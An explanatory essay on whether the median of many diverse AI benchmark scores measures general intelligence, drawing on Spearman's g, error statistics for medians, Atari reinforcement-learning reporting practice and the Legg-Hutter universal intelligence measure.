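# Whether the median of many diverse benchmarks measures general intelligence in AI, and the limits of combined benchmark scores

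## What the proposal claims

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a model scores a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and split each one into a task, a metric and a "phenomenon", the thing the task and metric stand in for. For GSM8K the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and few people care about the word problems themselves.

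Companies that release a new model usually publish its results on many benchmarks. Comparing many models on a dozen or more scores each is hard, so people use a composite index, which is one number computed from a model's scores on several benchmarks. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the scores into one number or one ranking. Examples include the mean, the median (the middle score when the scores are in order), and a vote in which each benchmark ranks the models. The research group Epoch AI uses a statistical model to compute its composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

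One proposal is that a model's median result measures how general its intelligence is, if the benchmarks are diverse enough.

Every benchmark score mixes two things. One is a general ability that the model brings to all tasks. The other is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark: perhaps the model met the questions during training, or knows a great deal of law, or stumbles over the answer format. Write $x_{ij}$ for the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, $g_i$ for the model's general ability and $s_{ij}$ for the peculiar part. Then

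$$x_{ij} = g_i + s_{ij}$$

If the benchmarks are diverse, their peculiarities are unrelated. Some raise a given model's score and others lower it. Over many benchmarks, about half the scores should therefore land above the model's general ability, $g_i$, and half below, so the median should be close to $g_i$.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) makes a related but weaker argument. Kearns observes that single benchmarks are unreliable because test questions leak into training data, developers game popular leaderboards and human annotators mark wrong answers as right. But combining many separate mathematics benchmarks should improve the estimate of a model's mathematical ability "simply by the law of large numbers". Kearns then argues for combining the scores with formal measurement models, so the paper does not defend a raw average. The median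 proposal assumes considerably more, because it is fairly clear what fifty mathematics tests have in common, but an open question whether fifty tests spanning mathematics, law, coding and pictures have anything in common.

### Three models on five benchmarks

The scores below are invented, in percent.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Law | Image puzzles | Mean | Median | Rank by mean | Rank by median |
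|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 57 | 60 | 66 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 95 | 55 | 52 | 58 | 50 | 62 | 55 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 72 | 74 | 70 | 69 | 5 | 58 | 70 | 3 | 1 |

The two rules give opposite rankings. By the mean, B comes first because of one very high score in mathematics, and C comes last because of one very low score on images.

Suppose B's developer had trained it on problems nearly identical to the mathematics benchmark, and C solves image puzzles perfectly well but writes its answers in a form the scoring program cannot read. The formatting problem is realistic, since Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured output formats, which can be hard for models in themselves. In this case the median is a good summary, because B's 95 and C's 5 don't reflect their abilities, and the median is unaffected by how extreme those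 scores are.

The same scores could also occur if B really is a superb mathematician and C really cannot make sense of pictures. The 95 and the 5 would then be the two most informative entries in the table, but the median would still discard them. The scores alone can't show whether these results are accidents or reflect real strengths and weaknesses, so someone has to look at the training data and the models' actual answers. The equation above implicitly treats them as accidents, because it counts everything that differs from one benchmark to the next as "peculiar".

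The example also assumes that all five benchmarks still separate the models, but many real benchmarks no longer do. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the uncertainty expected from a limited number of test questions. Their saturation index is near one when the gap is small relative to that uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The index can also be high when the top models cluster at a low score, which the researchers prefer to call stagnation.

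A median can hide differences between leading models when most of its benchmarks are saturated. If every leading model scores around 95% on three benchmarks out of five, then every leading model has a median of around 95%, whatever it scores on the other two. Benchmarks that are far too hard cause the same problem, because all the models score near zero. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that a benchmark can compare models only while they are "in the middle", and at the present pace of progress they do not stay there long.

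### Spearman's schoolboys

The idea of a general ability behind many scores comes from psychology. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) studied the pupils of a preparatory school for boys. He used their class rankings in Classics, French, English and mathematics, a ranking of their musical talent, and a laboratory measurement of how finely they could tell two tones apart. He then computed the correlation between each pair of measures, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between telling tones apart and musical talent to 0.83 between Classics and French. Boys who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, even when the measures had little visible connection. Psychologists now call this pattern a positive manifold.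 Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that whatever else goes into each branch is specific to it. His data covered only 22 boys, but later researchers have found the same pattern in many other populations and sets of tests.

AI benchmarks look similar at first sight. Across 17 of them, Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73.

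Spearman also made an argument close to the cancellation step. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), he named the common element $g$ and wrote each score as a $g$ part plus a specific part. He said testers could get a crude measure of $g$ by the "seemingly unscientific" course of pooling very miscellaneous tests, because the many specific factors would "more or less neutralise each other". He was writing about pooled scores and made no special case for the median. Advocates of diverse benchmarks tend to omit his caveat that the pool does not supply an average of a person's abilities, or even a representative sample of them, which he thought was impossible to get.

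A tester might want diverse tests for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is to sample fairly everything a mind can do, so that the summary describes the whole. The other is only to make the tests' peculiarities unrelated, so that they cancel out when the scores are combined. Spearman wanted diversity for the second reason. A set of benchmarks could serve that purpose while leaving out most of what people use AI for.

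He also explained when the cancelling fails. His example was a pair of tests in which people cross out every letter *a* on a printed page, and then every letter *e*. Someone quick at crossing out letters does well on both, so adding the second test reinforces the peculiarity of the first. He had the same problem with marks for Latin grammar and Latin translation, partly because some of the children had studied Latin longer than the others.

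AI benchmarks also share sources of error. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching to score answers. A model that reasons well but phrases its answers oddly will lose points on many of the benchmarks that use exact matching. These shared losses cannot cancel out, and in the median they look like a lack of general ability.

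Spearman's scheme also differs from the simple equation in that it gave each test its own weight, because some abilities depended on $g$ far more than others did. In his 1904 data, the ratio of the general part to the specific part ranged from 15:1 to 1:4. A plain median treats a test at 1:4 the same as a test at 15:1.

### Capability and generality

"General intelligence" can refer to two properties, and the proposal needs to specify which one it means. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. Generality is how evenly its competence is spread over different kinds of task. For example, two hypothetical systems could be tested on five kinds of task, each graded in difficulty from 1 to 10, and scored on each kind by the hardest level they handle reliably.

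| System | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Law | Image puzzles | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

P can do much harder things than Q in three areas but is close to useless in two, while Q is mediocre at everything. Q is clearly the more general system in the sense just defined, but P's median is much higher. P's median would also stay at 8 if its two scores of 1 rose to 8, although its scores would then be almost perfectly even.

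If "how general its intelligence is" means how even a system's abilities are, the proposal fails on arithmetic alone, because the median measures the level of the scores rather than their spread. A high median does guarantee some breadth, since at least half of the scores have to reach it. A system that scored 10 on mathematics and 1 on everything else would have a median of 1. But the other half of the scores could be much lower than the median. The more charitable reading, which is worth testing, is that the median estimates the level of ability a system brings to tasks in general.

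Several researchers have described the same gap. Hernández-Orallo (2019) writes in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that AI competitions moved to wider sets of tasks to deter specialisation, but that it is unclear whether the methods that perform best on them are the most general. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable within its domain. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how uniformly models performed across the subject areas within each of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Uniformity varied a lot between benchmarks, and where it was low, even a single benchmark's overall score could misrepresent broad competence.

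*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) goes further and proposes that evaluators stop trying to measure "intelligence". It defines generality as broad and reliable performance across many tasks, which it argues evaluators can measure directly without assuming an underlying intelligence. Someone who accepts this has little reason to use a median to estimate a hidden quantity, and would do better to publish the spread of the scores.

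### What would have to be true

The charitable version of the proposal rests on four claims.

1. A common ability exists.
2. Diverse tasks isolate it.
3. The median recovers it.
4. The result means something outside the tests.

Positive correlations alone do not establish that a common ability exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric $g$, a statistical regularity in a table of scores, from psychological $g$, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes a similar distinction for AI models ("Claudiness" is a smaller pattern, left over after the general one, that sets Anthropic's Claude models apart). In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the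 abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores.

Combining diverse tests isolates general intelligence only if it is the only important thing the tests have in common. Combining the scores cancels out what differs between tests, but not a narrower skill that they all require, such as reading exam questions in English.

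The claim about the median is statistical and could be false even if the common ability is real and the tests are well chosen. The median score matches $g_i$ only if the peculiarities raise scores about as often as they lower them. If most of the benchmarks have leaked into a model's training data, most of its scores are too high, and so is the median.

The last claim concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of it for their own benchmark. One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's success on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Taking a median over many benchmarks does not correct a weakness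 that most of them share. Kearns points out that users want to know whether a system can file their taxes or teach their children mathematics, and finding out requires comparing the index with performance on that kind of work.

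## When a median of scores recovers a common ability

The equation $x_{ij} = g_i + s_{ij}$ treats all benchmarks as equally hard and equally dependent on general ability. A more realistic version drops both assumptions:

$$x_{ij} = b_j + \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

The offset $b_j$ is higher for easier benchmarks. The loading $\lambda_j$ is the number of points that one unit of general ability adds to the score on benchmark $j$. The term $s_{ij}$ is the specific part, as before.

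Suppose that $K$ benchmarks happen to share one offset, $b$, and one positive loading, $\lambda$. Adding the same amount to every number in a list moves the median by that amount, so

$$\text{median}_j(x_{ij}) = b + \lambda g_i + \text{median}_j(s_{ij})$$

If the specific parts are independent and come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, their median gets closer to zero as $K$ grows, and the model's median score approaches $b + \lambda g_i$. This limit rises by $\lambda$ for every unit of $g_i$, so it is enough to rank models and compare the gaps between them, even though it isn't $g_i$ itself.

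The proposal works in an ideal case, where the benchmarks have common units, similar offsets and loadings, and independent, symmetric specific parts. Diversity helps only with independence, and it probably makes the other conditions harder to meet, because tests spanning law, coding and image puzzles are less likely to share units and loadings than a set of algebra tests.

### What happens when the conditions fail

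The median means very little unless the scores share a common unit. If one test reports the percentage of correct answers and another reports points in a video game, the median is just whichever number falls in the middle, and rescaling a single test can change how the AI systems rank. Even when every test reports percentages, going from 50% to 60% may take a much larger gain in ability on one test than on another.

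Differences in difficulty hurt the median more than the mean. When two models take the same benchmarks, the difficulty offsets add the same amount to both means, so they cancel when the means are compared, but not when the medians are. If difficulty varies a lot, the scores near the middle of a model's list come from a few benchmarks of middling difficulty, and the benchmark-specific parts of those scores largely determine the median.

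Unequal loadings can make the median stop responding to general ability. If 21 of 40 benchmarks have a loading of zero, a model's scores on them stay the same however much its general ability improves. The median eventually stops rising because it falls among those 21 scores. The mean keeps rising, at a bit under half the rate it would if all 40 benchmarks responded equally.

Symmetry fails when most of a model's accidents push its scores in the same direction. Suppose a model has trouble with answer formats and loses 40 points on a quarter of the benchmarks, so its mean falls by 10 points. If the other specific parts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, its median falls by only about 4.3, and would fall by the same amount if the loss were 80 points. The median is therefore biased too, but the bias is limited as long as the trouble affects fewer than half of the benchmarks.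 This also limits what a developer can gain by training on a few of the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of manipulation as election bribery.

### How large the error is

Even when every condition holds, a finite set of benchmarks leaves some error. Take specific parts that are independent and normal with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$ points, a loading of 1, and $K = 40$ benchmarks. The typical error of the mean (its standard deviation around the value it would have with endless benchmarks) is

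$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 1.6$$

For normal data, the error of the median is about $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times that of the mean, or 2.0 here. A median over 40 benchmarks is therefore about as precise as a mean over 25. The median is less precise because it uses only the order of most scores and not their size.

The median's disadvantage is worth accepting when extreme values of the specific part are common. If one specific part in ten comes from a much wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 40, the error of the mean rises to 2.5, while the error of the median barely changes.

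Correlation among the specific parts does far more damage. If every pair of them has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{K} + \rho\right)$$

Only the term divided by $K$ shrinks as benchmarks are added. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $K = 40$, the variance is $100 \times (0.02 + 0.20) = 22$, so the error is about 4.7, roughly three times the error with 40 independent benchmarks. As $K$ grows, the variance approaches 20 and the error approaches about 4.5. Forty of these correlated benchmarks reduce the error as much as between four and five independent ones would, and adding more can't reduce it below the error of five independent ones.

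| Specific parts, 40 benchmarks | Error of mean | Error of median |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal, standard deviation 10 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Same, but one in ten has standard deviation 40 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Independent and normal, but benchmark difficulty varies with standard deviation 20 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Normal, standard deviation 10, correlated at 0.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

If two models' general abilities differ by 5 points, the median over 40 benchmarks ranks them correctly about 96% of the time when the specific parts of their scores are independent. When those parts have a correlation of 0.2, this falls to about 77%.

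The value 0.2 is only an illustration of the harmful kind of correlation, which is whatever remains between benchmark scores after general ability is removed. People usually report the correlation between the scores themselves, such as Epoch AI's median of 0.73, and a common ability would produce high correlations of that sort. The remaining correlation is hard to measure because a quirk that all the benchmarks share, such as a preference for one style of answer, affects every score in the same way as $g_i$, so the scores alone can't separate the two.

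### Duplicates, hard tests and uneven models

A median also depends on which benchmarks are in the set, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. The scores in the next three examples are invented.

Near-duplicate benchmarks give the ability they test extra weight in the median. Suppose model R scores 80 in mathematics, 50 in coding and 40 in law, while model S scores 60 on all three. R's median is 50, so S is ahead. If two more mathematics tests that closely resemble the first are added, and R scores about 80 on both while S again scores 60, R's median jumps to 80 and R takes the lead, although we have learned nothing new about either model. The mean has the same weakness, but R's mean would rise less, from 57 to 66.

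Adding hard benchmarks can lower some models' medians more than others', which can change the ranking even though no model has changed. Suppose model T scores 90, 85, 70, 50 and 40 on five benchmarks and model U scores 65 on each. T's median is 70 and U's is 65. If two very hard benchmarks are added and both models score 5 on each, T's median drops to 50 while U's stays at 65, so U now ranks first despite doing no better than T on the new benchmarks. A ranking by mean would not reverse, because equal scores add the same amount to both models' totals.

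The worst case for the proposal is an uneven model, a more extreme version of system P. A model that scores 95 on five tasks and 0 on four has a higher median than a model that scores 60 on all nine (95 versus 60), even though its mean is lower (53 versus 60).

The median can also change sharply with one result. If the same model fails one more task, its median drops from 95 to 0. Medians are unstable whenever a model has few scores near the middle of its range, as a model with great strengths and great weaknesses does. Medians can also produce ties between models with different abilities. A model that scores 95 on four tasks and 60 on the other five has a median of 60, the same as the model that scores 60 on every task. Gordienko and colleagues mention such ties as an existing complaint against the median, which can fail to distinguish many of the models being compared.

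These profiles break the assumptions, because a model with five scores of 95 and four of 0 doesn't have specific parts scattered evenly around one level. But readers can't tell from a published median alone whether the assumptions held. Other rules penalise weakness more heavily. Some generalised means, for example, fall sharply when any score is near zero.

### The median on Atari games

Reinforcement learning trains a program (an "agent") by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers in this field used a median as their headline number for years. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced software that lets agents play games written for the Atari 2600, an old home console. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) summarises the reasons for choosing these games: they are varied enough to support a claim of generality, each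 is interesting in its own right, and people outside the field made them, so experimenters could not build in their own biases. These reasons are close to the argument for diverse benchmarks.

Most papers settled on a collection of 57 games. Researchers typically train one learning algorithm, with the same settings, from scratch on each game separately. The median therefore describes how widely a learning method works, whereas people want to know how broad a single trained language model's abilities are.

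Raw game scores have no common unit. In Breakout the human reference score is about 32 points and in Atlantis it is about 29,000. Researchers deal with this by using the human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than pressing buttons at random, and 1 (or 100%) means it matches the human reference player. The scores have no upper limit.

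DeepMind's 2015 agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned 49 of the games from screen pixels. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that it reached more than 75% of a professional player's level in over half the games, so its median was above 75%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reported a median of 93.5% and a mean of 241.1%.

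Their table of individual games shows the reason for the difference. DQN scored 2,539% in Video Pinball, 1,708% in Boxing and 1,327% in Breakout. Those three games make up about 47% of the sum used to compute the mean, and the mean over the other 46 games is about 136%. The percentages are so high partly because of the human reference scores. In Boxing, the human tester scored 4.3 points and random play scored 0.1, so the denominator is only 4.2 and DQN's 71.8 points become 1,708%. Later researchers used a human score of 12.1 for Boxing, listed in *Atari-5* (2022), which would make the same performance about 596%.

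The mean had been misleading even before DQN. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, one of the five learning methods had a much higher average score than the rest, entirely because of one game, Zaxxon. The advantage disappeared in the medians. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six improvements to DQN into one agent and used the median over 57 games as its main measure, explaining that the mean is "dominated by a few games" in which agents score far above humans. DQN's median was 79%, and the combined agent's was 223%.

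That was a good reason to avoid the mean on Atari, but it applies only partly to language models. Benchmarks that report the percentage of correct answers can't go above 100%, so they can't produce a score like 2,539%. Unusually low scores are still possible, and a median protects against those.

### What the Atari median hid

Adding hard tests can lower an agent's median score even when the agent stays the same. In an early example, van Hasselt and colleagues tested Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, from starting positions taken from human play. Its median was 88.4% on the original 49 games. Their tables also give results for eight additional games, and the median over all 57 works out to 69.5%, about 19 points lower. The agent played seven of the eight additional games badly.

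A median can hide changes that help on some games and hurt on others. Hessel and colleagues removed the components of the Rainbow agent one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the "dueling" network design made no significant difference to the median, but the design seemed to help in games that the agent already played at above human level and to hurt in games that it played badly. They saw this because they also counted the games in which the agent reached each of five thresholds, from 20% to 500% of human performance.

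*The Reactor* (2017) objected that a median effectively ignores the very easy and very hard games. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the hard games, an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward. If the median is above 100%, scoring 2,500 points there raises it no more than scoring nothing, because both results are below human level and so below the median. Researchers therefore have little reason to work on the hardest games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) warned that developers could get a high median by tuning an algorithm's settings for the games near the middle.

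By 2020 the best agents had median scores many times human level but still failed completely at a few games. Badia and colleagues built Agent57 to fix this, and it was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. Besides the median, they reported low percentiles, including the 5th, which is the score an agent exceeds on about 95% of the games. They also reported a capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100% and any score below zero as zero.

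| Agent | Median (%) | 20th percentile (%) | 5th percentile (%) | Games above human | Capped mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2,382 | 171 | 0.03 | 51 | 89.9 |
| R2D2 | 1,936 | 215 | 50 | 52 | 94.3 |
| Agent57 | 1,933 | 325 | 117 | 57 | 100.0 |
| NGU | 1,360 | 226 | 64 | 51 | 95.1 |

MuZero has the highest median of the four agents but the lowest capped mean, and it did no better than random play in the game Venture. R2D2 and Agent57 have almost the same median, but R2D2 falls short of the human reference in five games and Agent57 in none. Ranked by median alone, Agent57 would be third, behind two agents with large gaps in what they could learn. The invented model with four zeros has the same problem in a more extreme form.

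Badia and colleagues considered the capped score a better description of general performance because it emphasizes the games below human level. However, it gives no credit for performance beyond the human reference, and they acknowledged that MuZero's results showed Agent57 still had a lot of room to improve on average. If generality means competence everywhere, though, the low percentiles and the capped mean measure it much more directly than the median.

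All of these scores also depend on which human players serve as the reference. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), replaced the usual reference player with human world records. Rainbow's median fell from 223% to 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported a median of 830% for its agent against ordinary gamers but a capped mean of 38% against the records. Changing the reference rescales the scores in different games by different amounts, so a different game can become the median and two agents can switch ranks.

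### Too few training runs

The specific parts in the equation are lasting features of a model on a test. Atari researchers faced another source of error, because training the same algorithm twice on the same game can give very different scores. Five runs on each of 50 or more games take over 1,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, so most papers relied on a few runs and published one number without a margin of error.

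Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much this mattered. They used Atari 100k, a version of the test with 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on every game. Then they repeatedly drew small groups of runs at random from the 100, treated each group as the data for a separate paper, and computed the median that paper would have reported.

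The medians varied widely from one draw to the next, and many published values were well above or below the algorithm's expected score. In one case, the published scores probably ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median takes closer to 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly believed were enough. In another test, they compared an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish an improvement of 25% and 100 runs to establish one of 10%.

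They also found that the median from a few runs is biased, meaning it is wrong even on average. Random variation changes which games are near the middle of the list, and the median of noisy averages generally differs from the median of the true averages. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by more than a third of SPR's advantage over a competitor. The size and even the direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so comparing two algorithms doesn't cancel it.

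Their more basic objection was that the median is a poor indicator of overall performance, no matter how many runs are used to estimate it, because scores of zero on nearly half of the tasks leave it unchanged.

They proposed replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. This is a compromise between the mean, which drops no scores, and the median, which drops almost all of them. In their experiments, the interquartile mean had much smaller margins of error than the median and needed far fewer runs to detect the same improvement.

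The interquartile mean also handles the uneven model better. A quarter of nine scores is roughly two, so the two highest and two lowest are dropped. The model with five scores of 95 and four of 0 is left with 0, 0, 95, 95 and 95, which average 57. The model with 60 on everything ranks higher, with an interquartile mean of 60. However, a model that scored 95 on seven tasks and 0 on two would have an interquartile mean of 95. The measure still discards complete failures on up to a quarter of the tasks, and it would not have shown MuZero's failure in Venture.

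For this reason Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting the interquartile mean together with the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human level, with no credit for exceeding it. They also proposed performance profiles, which are curves that show, for every possible score, the fraction of runs that exceeded it. The median of the pooled runs is the score at which this curve crosses one half. If one agent's curve lies above another's everywhere, that agent is better by any reasonable summary, but with many tasks the curves usually cross. The IQN algorithm, for example, seemed better than Rainbow at scores above twice human level and worse below that, so which is better overall depends on the range of scores someone cares about.

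### Current practice

The median is no longer the main summary score for Atari. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024), which presents a successor to Rainbow, reports an interquartile mean of 7.4 times human level in its abstract, whereas the original Rainbow paper relied on a median. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the interquartile mean with confidence intervals as best practice. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean as its headline result and adds performance profiles. Its reason for avoiding the plain mean is the long-standing one that games such as Breakout and Boxing produce enormous scores.

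Some researchers still report the median alongside other measures. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives the median, the interquartile mean, the mean and the optimality gap, all with 95% confidence intervals. *From Observations to Events* (2026) does the same and adds profiles and the probability that its method beats a competitor on a randomly chosen game.

The standard method for computing the intervals in these papers resamples training runs within each game but keeps the list of games fixed. The intervals therefore estimate how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training, but not how much they would vary with 57 different games. The second kind of variation matters more for a claim about general ability, and extra runs don't help to estimate it.

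It is also unclear how much independent information the 57 games contain. *Atari-5* introduced small subsets of games that predict an agent's median over the full collection. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses a subset of three games, Battle Zone, Name This Game and Phoenix. It takes the logarithm of each normalised score and combines the results with fixed weights. A supporter of the proposal could take this as evidence for it, since a common ability would make the median predictable from a few games. But the median would also be predictable if many of the games rewarded the same narrow skills, such as quick reactions to moving objects, and in that case the 57 games would behave like a much smaller set.

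## Which tasks should count

A median describes performance only on the tasks that went into it, whether Atari games or law exams. Benchmarks can be diverse only relative to some larger collection of tasks they should represent, and the median proposal doesn't define that collection. Researchers have tried to define it mathematically, by task difficulty, and from what psychologists know about human abilities.

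### Every task a computer could set

The most inclusive answer is to count everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then make the range as wide as they can, by including every environment that a computer program can describe. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so a chess game, a maze and a mathematics exam all qualify. No environment can pay out more than 1 in total. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

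$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all these environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. The exponent $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. They think an intelligent agent in an unfamiliar world reasons this way, and they want a test that rewards such reasoning on average.

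The example below is invented, and its programs are far shorter than real ones would be.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Small maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

Both agents have the same unweighted average, 0.33. With the weights, the learner scores 0.6/8 + 0.4/32 ≈ 0.088 and the specialist scores 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001, so the learner is about 90 times as intelligent by this measure. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

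The formula is a weighted sum, and its weights are poorly suited to a median. In the example, the repeating pattern has about 80% of the total weight, so each agent's weighted median would be its score on that pattern.

The simplicity weights would also make filing taxes count for practically nothing, because a program describing a tax return and the laws behind it would be enormous. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since so much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* objects to the weights. It welcomes judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

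### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines can change $K$ only by a limited amount, because one machine can run a translator of fixed length for the other. Even a few extra bits change the weights a great deal, though they hardly affect the measured complexity of a long file.

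Suppose another machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 3 bits and the repeating pattern takes 10. The learner's score drops to 0.013, the specialist's rises to 0.125, and the ranking reverses. A difference of seven bits changes a weight by a factor of 128.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be severe, even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They moved almost all the weight from the ordinary environments to a new one, in which AIXI's usual first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the new environment has 99% of the weight,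 AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

These weights are as legitimate as the original ones, because every computable environment still has some weight. Dividing the ordinary weights by 100 has about the same effect as making every program seven bits longer.

In another construction, one heavily weighted environment gives no further reward to any agent that departs from a chosen policy. This lets any computable policy, including doing nothing, score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

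Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, which testers would need in order to rule these machines out as perverse. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to identify natural machines from how easily universal machines can simulate one another. It failed because the stable distribution it needed does not exist. Testers could insist on a machine with a short translator to some standard machine, but they would still have to choose the standard machine.

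*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests a more modest requirement, that the machine treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. This would rule out some machines but wouldn't determine which one to use. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), on prediction, also gives only a partial answer, that any class of machines good for prediction must exclude those that produce arbitrary weights.

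*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that, for approximations a real computer can run, the choice between a natural machine and a bizarre one could make a difference forever. A common defence in the theory of prediction, that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data, need not hold for these approximations.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence on the choice of machine could be useful. Someone who wanted to measure chess intelligence could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are easy to program. This is a reasonable way to use the formula, but it would give a different score for every purpose instead of a single measure of general intelligence.

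Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a working test. They randomly generated programs in a tiny language with eight basic symbols and used them as environments. Random sampling produces short programs more often, so simpler environments automatically get more weight. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and flipped the sign of the rewards at random so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

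They acknowledged that the choice of language favours some environments over others. A language like Lisp, which is built around lists, would favour environments with list-like structure, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A machine that resembled the real world would suit the real world best, but it would be far harder to build. Their simple language favours small abstract puzzles, rather like those in some IQ tests. So a tester who counts every computable task still chooses the subject matter by picking a language, though the choice is harder to notice.

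### Difficulty in place of subject labels

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) describes a general agent as one that solves everything up to some level of difficulty, while a specialist solves some hard tasks and fails easy ones. This approach avoids dividing tasks into subjects or comparing an agent with rivals.

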